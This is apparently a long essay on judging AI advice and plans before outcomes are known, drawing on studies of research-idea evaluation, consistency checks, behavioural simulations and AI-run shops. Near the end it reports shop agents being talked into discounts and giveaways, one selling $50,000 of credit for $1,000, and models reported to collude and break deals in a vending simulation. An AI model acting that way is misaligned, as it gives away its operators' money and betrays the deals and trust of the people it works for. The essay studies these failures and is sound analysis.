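An explanation may contain a false statement that people can notice even if they cannot check the rest. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI was asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It said yes, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. If the AI had only said "yes", they would have had no contradiction to notice. Likewise, a councillor may know that one of the bus routes in the adviser's argument closed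 in March.

An explanation may also reveal that a plan conflicts with what the listener wants. Suppose the adviser mentions that drivers will switch partly because the scheme removes 200 parking spaces. A councillor who has promised the shopkeepers to keep those spaces can vote against the plan even if she has no view on journey times, and she knows her promises better than the adviser does.

Other statements give her something to look up, such as how many residents live within walking distance of a stop. Zhu and colleagues found that new information helped readers catch errors. For mathematics, this was a comparison with other answers from the same model, and for factual questions, it was outside fact-checking. Rewording explanations or adding suitable expressions of doubt didn't help.

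None of this verifies the conclusion. Suppose the four steps in the bus-lane argument, from faster buses to shorter journeys, each have an 80% chance of being true if the ones before them are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the council confirms that buses would run faster, the chance rises only to about 51%. The gain may be even smaller in practice, because the step that is easiest to confirm is often the one that people doubted least.

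Finding a false step in the argument doesn't settle whether the plan will work either, since journeys might still get shorter for some other reason. Fok and Weld point out that a person who rejects a bad explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch. Someone solving a maze can do that, but the council asked for advice because it couldn't solve the problem itself.

The adviser also chooses what to mention. Every figure in its paragraph could be accurate without the paragraph mentioning that delivery lorries will have nowhere to stop. Asking for the case against the plan, as Palod and colleagues did with exam answers, may reveal some of what the adviser left out.

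The council can also have its own people work out parts of the argument independently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same tendency to follow it when it was wrong. The city's traffic officer could estimate how many drivers would switch before reading the adviser's number. If the two estimates are far apart, the council will know which step to look into.

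## How well can a plan be judged before it is carried out?

The traffic officer's estimate is useful only if someone who knows roads can judge a plan before it starts. Bus corridors are a poor way to test this because a city opens so few of them. Research proposals are a better test case. Like a transport plan, a proposal recommends an action and predicts a result, but one researcher can carry out a small proposal in a few weeks. A study can then compare experts' opinions of the idea on paper with their opinions after seeing the results.

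### Forty-three ideas, before and after

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, made this comparison with ideas for research on language models. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the others. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who read the ideas without any results gave the AI's ideas higher scores, including for how well they expected the ideas to work.

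Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing who had written it. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

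| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected an idea to work, and afterwards it meant how well the idea had worked. The average score on this measure fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. If the true average drop were the same for both, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.003).

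The final scores are weaker evidence. The AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, at 4.13 against 4.78, but the difference is not significant when each idea gets one average score (p = 0.27). It is significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately (p = 0.01), but the four or five reviews of each project aren't independent, because they describe the same experiment. So although the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, the AI ideas may have been just as good.

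Reviewers could have misjudged individual human ideas even though the average score held steady, because rises for some ideas could offset falls for others. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before the experiments was, in most cases, only weakly related to its score afterwards. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most on paper even tended to excite them less after the experiments, although with 24 ideas this could be chance. Reviewers who could see the experiments also considered more factors and noticed weaknesses in the AI ideas that the first reviewers had overlooked.

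The scores given after the experiments are still opinions, and they partly reflect how well the researchers did the work. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, raise this as a general problem with judging ideas by carrying them out. It probably matters little here. The researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours, against 113 for the other group), but reviewers rated both groups' code as equally good and found that both had stayed about equally close to the original ideas.

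Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the size of the fall may not apply to them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, and the gap was widest for expected success. Reviewers in the earlier study had ranked the two the other way round. However, the human sample included only ideas that had made it into papers, while the AI proposals had not been filtered in this way.

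### Which of two ideas will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two methods would do better on a given set of tests. This question has a definite answer, whereas a reviewer's score out of ten is hard to call right or wrong. They took pairs of methods from conference papers that had compared them on at least three tests, and removed the results. The winner was the method that had done better on more of the tests.

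They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 such pairs and combined it with a program that looks up earlier papers. They tested this system on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data. It picked the winner 77% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. The researchers still did poorly for people working in their own field. Even the best researcher on each topic, picked afterwards by score, was right only 60% of the time.

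Papers usually present a new method that beats an older one, so a judge might do well just by guessing that the newer method wins. Wen, Si and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Its accuracy also held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas. The experts were easier to mislead, and often preferred the worse idea when its mathematics was more complex.

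All of these pairs came from published papers, so they leave out ideas that failed so badly nobody wrote them up. Another test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas. The system scored 63.6%, but even 35 predictions would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so this score doesn't rule out guessing.

Judges were useful only with training. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, which is not evidence of skill. The test presented each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, but a judge that consistently followed an irrelevant preference, such as always picking the longer description, could score about 50%.

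When Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 77.0% for the version trained to give only the answer. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor, because GPT-4.1 had written that reasoning before it could do the task. Whatever the cause, the most accurate model in the study gives only an answer, without reasons. A research manager could still use it to decide which idea to try first, because its accuracy was measured on 1,585 pairs of ideas with known winners.

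Newer tests also score judgement against results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looks at points in a long task where an AI agent could take one of two directions. A model chooses between them before it sees what happened, and the recorded outcome decides which was better. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model reads about a biology experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so a model can't have read them. With so few results, a judge that was right half the time would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

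### Using other people's opinions as the answers

Carrying out each idea took about a hundred hours in the study of 43 ideas, so many tests of judges use experts' opinions as the correct answers instead. For one such test, *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and turned them back into proposals by removing the results. They labelled 641 of the 1,099 proposals sound and 458 unsound, based on the scores that the conference's reviewers had given the papers' methods.

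Twelve language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. In a second round, they were told to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the averages for the 12 models.

| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
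| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The models approved far fewer proposals under the strict instructions, but on average they were no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. At these rates, approval under the ordinary instructions raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 58% to only 63%. A rejection is more informative, raising the chance that the proposal is unsound from 42% to 69%.

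The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the ordinary instructions, approving 74.6% of sound proposals and 35.4% of unsound ones, but it rejected every proposal under the strict instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instructions. Its approval rate for unsound proposals fell from 71.8% to 27.8%, and it still approved two thirds of the sound ones.

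The conference reviewers had read the whole paper, so they may have marked down some proposals for faults that only appeared in the results. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals using only the text the models had seen. Under the ordinary instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a harder judgement, whether a proposal is worth pursuing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers in the field scored them. Four people scored the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

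The researchers hardly agreed at first. When one preferred one proposal to another, someone from the other pair of researchers had the same preference 53% of the time, and 49% after the discussions. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to revised scores that researchers felt strongly confident about. They then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

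The best model, Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time, with a margin of about ten points. The other 18 models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question neatly, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on that. Removing the question improved the models' scores by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

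The comparison with people is less clear than the figures of 60% and 77% make it look, because the 77% applies only to pairs selected for being easy to agree on. The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for each set of 15. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

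The largest of these studies, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the problems studied in recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists who wrote those papers then rated hypotheses close to their own work from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

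Three models from 2025 rated the hypotheses under the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models rated nearly every hypothesis a little above the middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones very low scores. The models also rated ideas from other models higher than the scientists' ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36.

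Training made a difference here too. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. The model agreed with the scientists more often than reviewers agreed with each other, which at first glance makes it a better judge than another expert would be.

Systems that generate research ideas already rely on judges of this kind. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two language models to rank their system's proposals against those of other systems, and carried out none of the proposals. IdeaScientist is built on the model Qwen3.6-27B. The same model scored IdeaScientist's proposals and those of its rivals, which risks the same bias as when GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own chess explanations.

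### Agreement is not accuracy

A judge that agrees with experts is accurate only if the experts are. The study of paired research methods shows that experts can often agree with each other and still be wrong. Each expert agreed with their group's majority vote 75.1% of the time, which Wen, Si and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. Yet the majority vote was right only 48.9% of the time.

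Even the 75.1% is less impressive than it looks, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people each toss a coin, any one of them is in the majority whenever at least two of the other four tosses match theirs. The chance of that is 11/16, or about 69%.

When two judges choose between two possible answers, how often they agree puts only loose limits on their accuracy. Suppose they agree on 77% of pairs. On the other 23%, exactly one of them is right, which adds 11.5 percentage points to their average accuracy. That average can therefore be anywhere from 11.5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 88.5%, if they are right whenever they agree.

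An extra assumption is needed to get from agreement to accuracy. The usual one is that the judges make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p*, the chance that they agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 77% then means that each judge is right either about 87% of the time or only 13% of the time, since the formula gives 77% for both. But experts in one field rarely make independent mistakes, because they have read the same papers. They may also all be too easily impressed by complex mathematics, in which case they will agree on the wrong idea.

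Even on the favourable reading, a test like TASTE can't show that a judge is better than the experts. If the chosen answers are right 87% of the time, a judge who never makes a mistake will score only 87%, because the test marks it wrong whenever the chosen answer is wrong. Nobody has carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which proposal in each pair was better.

A trained model can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other, even if it contains no more knowledge than they have. Suppose each expert's rating is the sum of an opinion shared across the field and a personal quirk, and that the two vary equally. The ratings of any two experts will then correlate at 0.5. The ratings of a model that has learned only the shared opinion will correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with each expert's. The model agrees more closely because it has no quirks of its own, but it has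 also learned any mistakes in the shared opinion.

Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses resembling their own as more feasible and more likely to be true. The scientists may have been right, since they had studied the question and often had data on it. But a model trained on their ratings could learn to mark down unfamiliar ideas whether or not those ideas would work. The same preference may partly explain why experts in *IdeaTaste* gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals that no human paper shared.

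### Errors that show without an outcome

Some mistakes can be caught without knowing the result or trusting an expert. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ask a model several related questions and look for answers that can't all be true. In one of their examples, the model forecasts the 2026 football World Cup. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so its chance of getting through must be at least as high as its chance of winning.

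Suppose a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. We could tell before the tournament that at least one of these figures was wrong, because a team must survive the group stage to win, so the second figure should be at least as large as the first. Closing the gap would take at least ten points of correction in total, so at least one figure must be off by five points or more, though this check can't show which.

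Written generally, a consistency rule has the form

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the questions and *f* gives the model's answers. *P* is a relation between the questions, such as "the first event can't happen without the second", and *Q* is the relation the answers must then have, such as "the first probability is no higher than the second". Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that hold without exception. This approach misses some errors, but every violation it finds is real.

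Chess has many such rules. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. Rotating the board can't change this either if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on hundreds of thousands of positions, letting it search enough to play at a superhuman level. Its evaluations ranged from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

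| Change that should leave the evaluation the same | Positions | Evaluation moved by over 0.1 | Evaluation moved by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Giving each side the other's position | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

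Serious contradictions occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions, or 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could force checkmate. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to about seven. A program that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random testing.

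Language models did worse on questions about the world. Fluri and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. The models sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible, since a record stands until someone beats it. In bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to release a defendant when a crime was added to their record. A single bail decision is hard to check by its outcome, because if a defendant stays in jail, nobody can see what they would have done outside.

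Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2026, Baig and colleagues showed models the same two research proposals in both orders. The order shouldn't matter, but swapping it moved some models' stated probability that one proposal was better by as much as 25 percentage points. Bao and colleagues found that language models changed their preference between two hypotheses when the question was reworded without changing its logical meaning. SoundnessBench offers a less clear case. GPT-5.4 went from approving most sound proposals to approving none when it was given strict instructions, but those instructions asked for a higher standard, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other.

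A council could run checks like these on its adviser in an afternoon. It could ask the adviser to compare bus lanes with a congestion charge, then ask again with the order reversed. If the adviser preferred whichever option came first, the council would know not to rely on the comparison. It could also ask whether journeys would be shorter if 500 drivers switched to buses, and then if 1,000 did.

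### What a consistent answer leaves open

Passing such a check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of surviving the group stage would pass, even if both figures were far too high. A model can also become consistent without becoming accurate. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, which removes any contradiction caused by the order. Nearly all the models still scored close to chance. The models that the order affected most also tended to be the worst judges, so consistency did carry some information.

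The bus-lane plan can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the adviser's summary predicts an average journey of 25 minutes. An appendix says that a third of travellers will take the bus, in 20 minutes, and the rest will drive, in 30. The average of those journeys is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 30 \approx 26.7 \text{ minutes}$$

The summary and the appendix can't both be right, and simple arithmetic is enough to show this before the first lane opens. The average would be 25 minutes only if half of all travellers took the bus. Suppose the council points this out, and the adviser replies with a corrected appendix in which half of them do. The figures are now consistent, but the council knows no more than before about how many drivers will leave their cars at home.

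## Can a simulation replace the playout?

The council could ask engineers to build a computer model of the road, add the bus lanes and run a year of rush hours overnight. The engineers could also reset the model as often as they liked and run it with and without the lanes from the same starting point, which they can't do on the real road.

A chess program runs the actual rules of chess, so a checkmate on the screen would also be a checkmate on a board, whereas a traffic simulation runs a description of how drivers behave. If that description is wrong, the simulation will still run without errors and produce a wrong answer. Chess has this problem only when the reason for a plan depends on the mistakes people make, as in Leela's handicap games.

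### What a traffic model tests and what it assumes

A traffic model is good at testing the first of the four steps in the adviser's reason, that buses run faster in their own lane. It can also calculate how many cars fit into the remaining lane. Engineers can measure how closely cars follow each other and how long buses wait at stops, then compare the model's journey times with real ones on today's road.

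The second step, drivers switching to the bus, is harder, because the model needs a formula for how people choose between bus and car. A simple one is

$$\text{share by bus} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here *t* is the number of minutes by which the bus is faster, *a* sets the share who take the bus when bus and car are equally fast, and *b* is how strongly people respond to a faster bus. Suppose a fifth of travellers take the bus now, when both take 30 minutes. Then *a* is about −1.39. Once the lanes open, the bus takes 20 minutes and, to keep the example simple, the car still takes 30.

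| Value of *b* | Share by bus | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody switches) | 20% | 28.0 minutes |
| 0.03 | 25% | 27.5 minutes |
| 0.07 | 33% | 26.7 minutes |
| 0.14 | 50% | 25.0 minutes |

The simulation gives the adviser's forecast of 25 minutes if *b* is 0.14, but somebody has to choose *b* before the simulation starts. The city can't measure *b* on this road because the bus there has never been ten minutes faster than the car. The simulated result therefore depends on assuming the part of the reason that the council most wanted to test.

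In the first row, the lanes open but nobody can switch. No real city can try this, but a simulation can do it in one run. In this example, faster journeys for existing bus passengers account for two of the five minutes saved. A full traffic model would also calculate how much the cars slow down when four fifths of travellers have to share one lane, and might find that the average journey gets longer.

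The engineers can also run the model to find out what share of drivers would have to switch for the plan to work. If the answer is 40% and no similar scheme has led more than 10% to switch, the council can drop the plan without knowing *b* exactly.

### How small errors grow

Suppose each step of a simulation has a 99% chance of being right, the errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of getting all 100 steps right in a 100-step simulation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A chess program makes no such errors when it moves the pieces, however long the game lasts.

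Some errors do little harm. If too many simulated drivers leave home early on Monday, the simulation can still start Tuesday correctly. But other errors build up, and a model that overstates the growth in bus passengers by 1% every month will have 82% too many after five years.

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of build-up in simulations where language models play the people. They recreated 30 classic social experiments, changed one condition in each (such as who could see what information), and let the simulated participants act. They also asked the same models to predict directly which way each effect would go.

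The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, correctly predicted the direction of an effect 92% of the time when asked. When it simulated the participants, the effect was in the right direction in 66% of runs and the wrong direction in 21%. Telling the model its own prediction before the simulation made no clear difference.

Across the eight models, simulations did worse when more steps lay between the changed condition and the outcome. This fits with errors building up, although the 30 experiments also differed in other ways. The wording of the instructions mattered too. With GLM-5.3, rephrasing the instruction to play a role raised the score, the share of right directions minus the share of wrong ones, from 0.22 to 0.59.

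Using a simulator to choose between plans adds another error. Suppose a planner tries 100 versions of the bus-lane scheme that are all equally good, and the simulator's estimate of the time saved has a random error with a standard deviation of one minute. The version with the highest estimate will be the one whose saving is most overestimated, on average by about 2.5 minutes if the errors are normally distributed. With ten versions the average overestimate is about 1.5 minutes, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

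If the versions really do differ, choosing the winner still helps. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of their true savings and *s* that of the simulator's error. When both are normally distributed, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

If both are one minute, the best-scoring of 100 versions looks about 3.5 minutes better than average but is really about 1.8 minutes better. The council would be right to prefer it, but should not promise voters 3.5 minutes.

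Rerunning the winning plan with fresh random numbers removes exaggeration due to chance. It doesn't correct mistakes in the model, because the second run repeats them. If simulated drivers never use side streets, a planner that searches thousands of schemes may well pick one that works only for that reason. The program trained to attack KataGo found KataGo's weakness by a similar search.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

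The council could replace the formula with a language model that plays each commuter, using an assigned age, job and home address. People who build such simulations often check them by comparing the simulated answers with those of real people.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this check using an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of 11 interventions about climate change, such as writing a letter to future generations, or none. The experiment measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, scored by how many trees they got planted by doing a task.

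Three language models received the participants' profiles, including age, country, politics and household appliances, and answered in their place. Li and Ji compared the language models with two simple statistical models, with every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
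| Two statistical models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models' answers were almost as realistic as the statistical models', with errors 1.07 times as large on average, but their errors in the effects were 2.10 times as large. The statistical models unsurprisingly did better, since they were fitted to real answers, but the difference is hardly noticeable in the first column alone.

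A simulation with smaller errors in its answers can have a larger error in its estimate of an effect, because an effect is the difference between two answers. Suppose one simulation puts everyone's support for a policy 20 points too high, both with and without the intervention. The errors cancel, so its estimate of the effect is exactly right. Another simulation puts support 3 points too high with the intervention and 3 points too low without it. Its answers are much more realistic, but its estimate of the effect is wrong by 6 points.

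Improving the first column can therefore make the second worse. Li and Ji searched for the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, using data from 5,093 people who had received no intervention, as a team with no experimental results would have to. The best prompt showed the model real answers from six similar people. It made individual answers more accurate for all three models but increased the error in the estimated effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of the effect on action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

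Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. It reduced the error in the effects in eight of the nine combinations, but it didn't consistently do better on the test of realism.

Simulated people also acted on their beliefs more than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 when GPT-4o-mini simulated them. A simulation of commuters may therefore overestimate how many of those who approve of buses would ride them.

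Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All three are small, old models, and current ones may estimate effects much better. But the arithmetic of the two columns is the same for any model, so realistic answers would still be weak evidence that the estimated effects are right.

### Predicting real experiments

Larger models have predicted experiments well. GPT-4 simulated Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones across 156 comparisons, according to a later analysis by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*

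A correlation doesn't show whether predicted effects are the right size, since predictions that were all twice the real size would still have a correlation of 1. The economics researcher Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's predictions were about twice the real size. He adds that combining them with human forecasts gave better predictions than either alone.

Shao and colleagues wanted to know how much it means when a simulated effect matches the real one. They compared GPT-4 with a rule that always predicts no effect. A prediction counts as a match if the 90% interval for its error lies within a chosen margin *δ*. If people's measured effect is *b* and its standard error is SE, the "no effect" rule gets a match whenever

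$$|b| + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects. The "no effect" rule matched 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched. The other 16 are the evidence that GPT-4 could predict how people respond, because a simulator that ignored the interventions would be expected to match fewer than two of them.

The margin has to be fixed in advance. If Shao and colleagues had picked a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, even a simulator that ignored the interventions would have appeared to beat the "no effect" rule about 49 times, compared with 63 times for GPT-4.

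They also tested a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on an experiment in which people were told that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed people's intention to speak out about global warming, and Sonnet matched that near-zero effect, so someone who checked only intentions would have thought the simulation was accurate. But the message also raised people's estimates of how much others support climate action by 0.351 standard deviations, while the estimates of Sonnet's simulated people moved by only 0.065.

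*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports better results from asking models to predict treatment effects directly, without simulating anyone. The models read the plans of studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers was used as the prediction.

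GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect. GPT-4's was only 10% lower in the survey experiments, although the reduction rose to 66% when Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions using the other experiments. The two models were tested on different sets of studies, so these figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4's improvement after rescaling suggests that a model's errors can be partly corrected when there are enough real results to compare its predictions with.

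Asking a model for a direct prediction therefore looks more promising than having it play a thousand commuters, and Zheng and colleagues found the same. But a direct prediction gives the council only a number for the whole plan. It doesn't play out the steps in the adviser's reason, so it can't show which step fails.

Training may improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. This made the simulated answers more like those of real people in studies the models had not seen, but more realistic answers may not improve predictions of effects.

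Effects that depend on circumstances are harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* cites a test on 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. If bus lanes persuade drivers to take the bus only while petrol is expensive, the plan depends on an interaction.

Simulations in weather forecasting and engineering have earned more trust because people constantly test them. Forecasters can compare yesterday's prediction with today's weather in thousands of places, and carmakers crash real cars to check their simulated crashes. These tests show how large the errors usually are and where the model stops working, so an imperfect simulation can still be very useful.

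A city can test its traffic model every day too, but only on ordinary traffic. Reproducing today's queues tests the model's realism, but the council needs to know how the queues will change when the lanes open, and the city may have no earlier example of such a change to test the model on.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put AI agents in charge of both simulated and real shops. In the simulation described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price, normal daily sales and how sharply sales fall when the price rises. The program then adjusts for the weekday, season and weather. AI also writes the suppliers' emails.

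Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. In its worst run it finished with $476, less than it started with.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small real shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, which doesn't happen when a formula replaces the customers. Anthropic also reports that the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave employees 25% off, although they were nearly all its customers. It kept charging $3 for a cola that staff could get free from the fridge next to it, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

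The comparison is imperfect because the model and its tools had changed, and many of the customers enjoyed tricking it. But the same thing happened elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users, and none of the machines had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by keeping the AI agent and the tasks the same and changing only the customers. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave their details up front and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not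 reliably behave more like real customers.

The council couldn't fix this by lowering every simulated result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look too good on moderately hard tasks but too bad on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

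Anthropic's shop later did much better and rarely had a week with a loss. The company had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, let the agent see what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The agent still nearly agreed to a contract to sell onions at a price fixed months ahead before an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. According to Futurism, an AI-run kiosk in a newspaper office bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

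Andon Labs then built Vending-Bench 2, a simulation more like the real shops. It includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a version with competing machines. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, though competition makes the two figures hard to compare.

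The new simulation may still leave out something important. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that a real café run by an AI called Mona was still not making a profit in November 2026 and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. The original Vending-Bench gave every product a normal level of sales from the start, so finding customers was not part of the task. Similarly, a traffic model may leave out delivery vans that park in the bus lane if nobody has seen them there yet.

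### When the planner and the simulator share a model

Anthropic also gave its shopkeeper an AI manager, partly to stop the discounts and giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the manager had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper, which makes sense because both ran on the same model.

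A simulator can fail as a check in the same way. Suppose the main assumption behind a plan is wrong 20% of the time. An independent simulator confirms 80% of right assumptions and 20% of wrong ones. The chance that an assumption is wrong even though the simulator confirmed it is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 6\%$$

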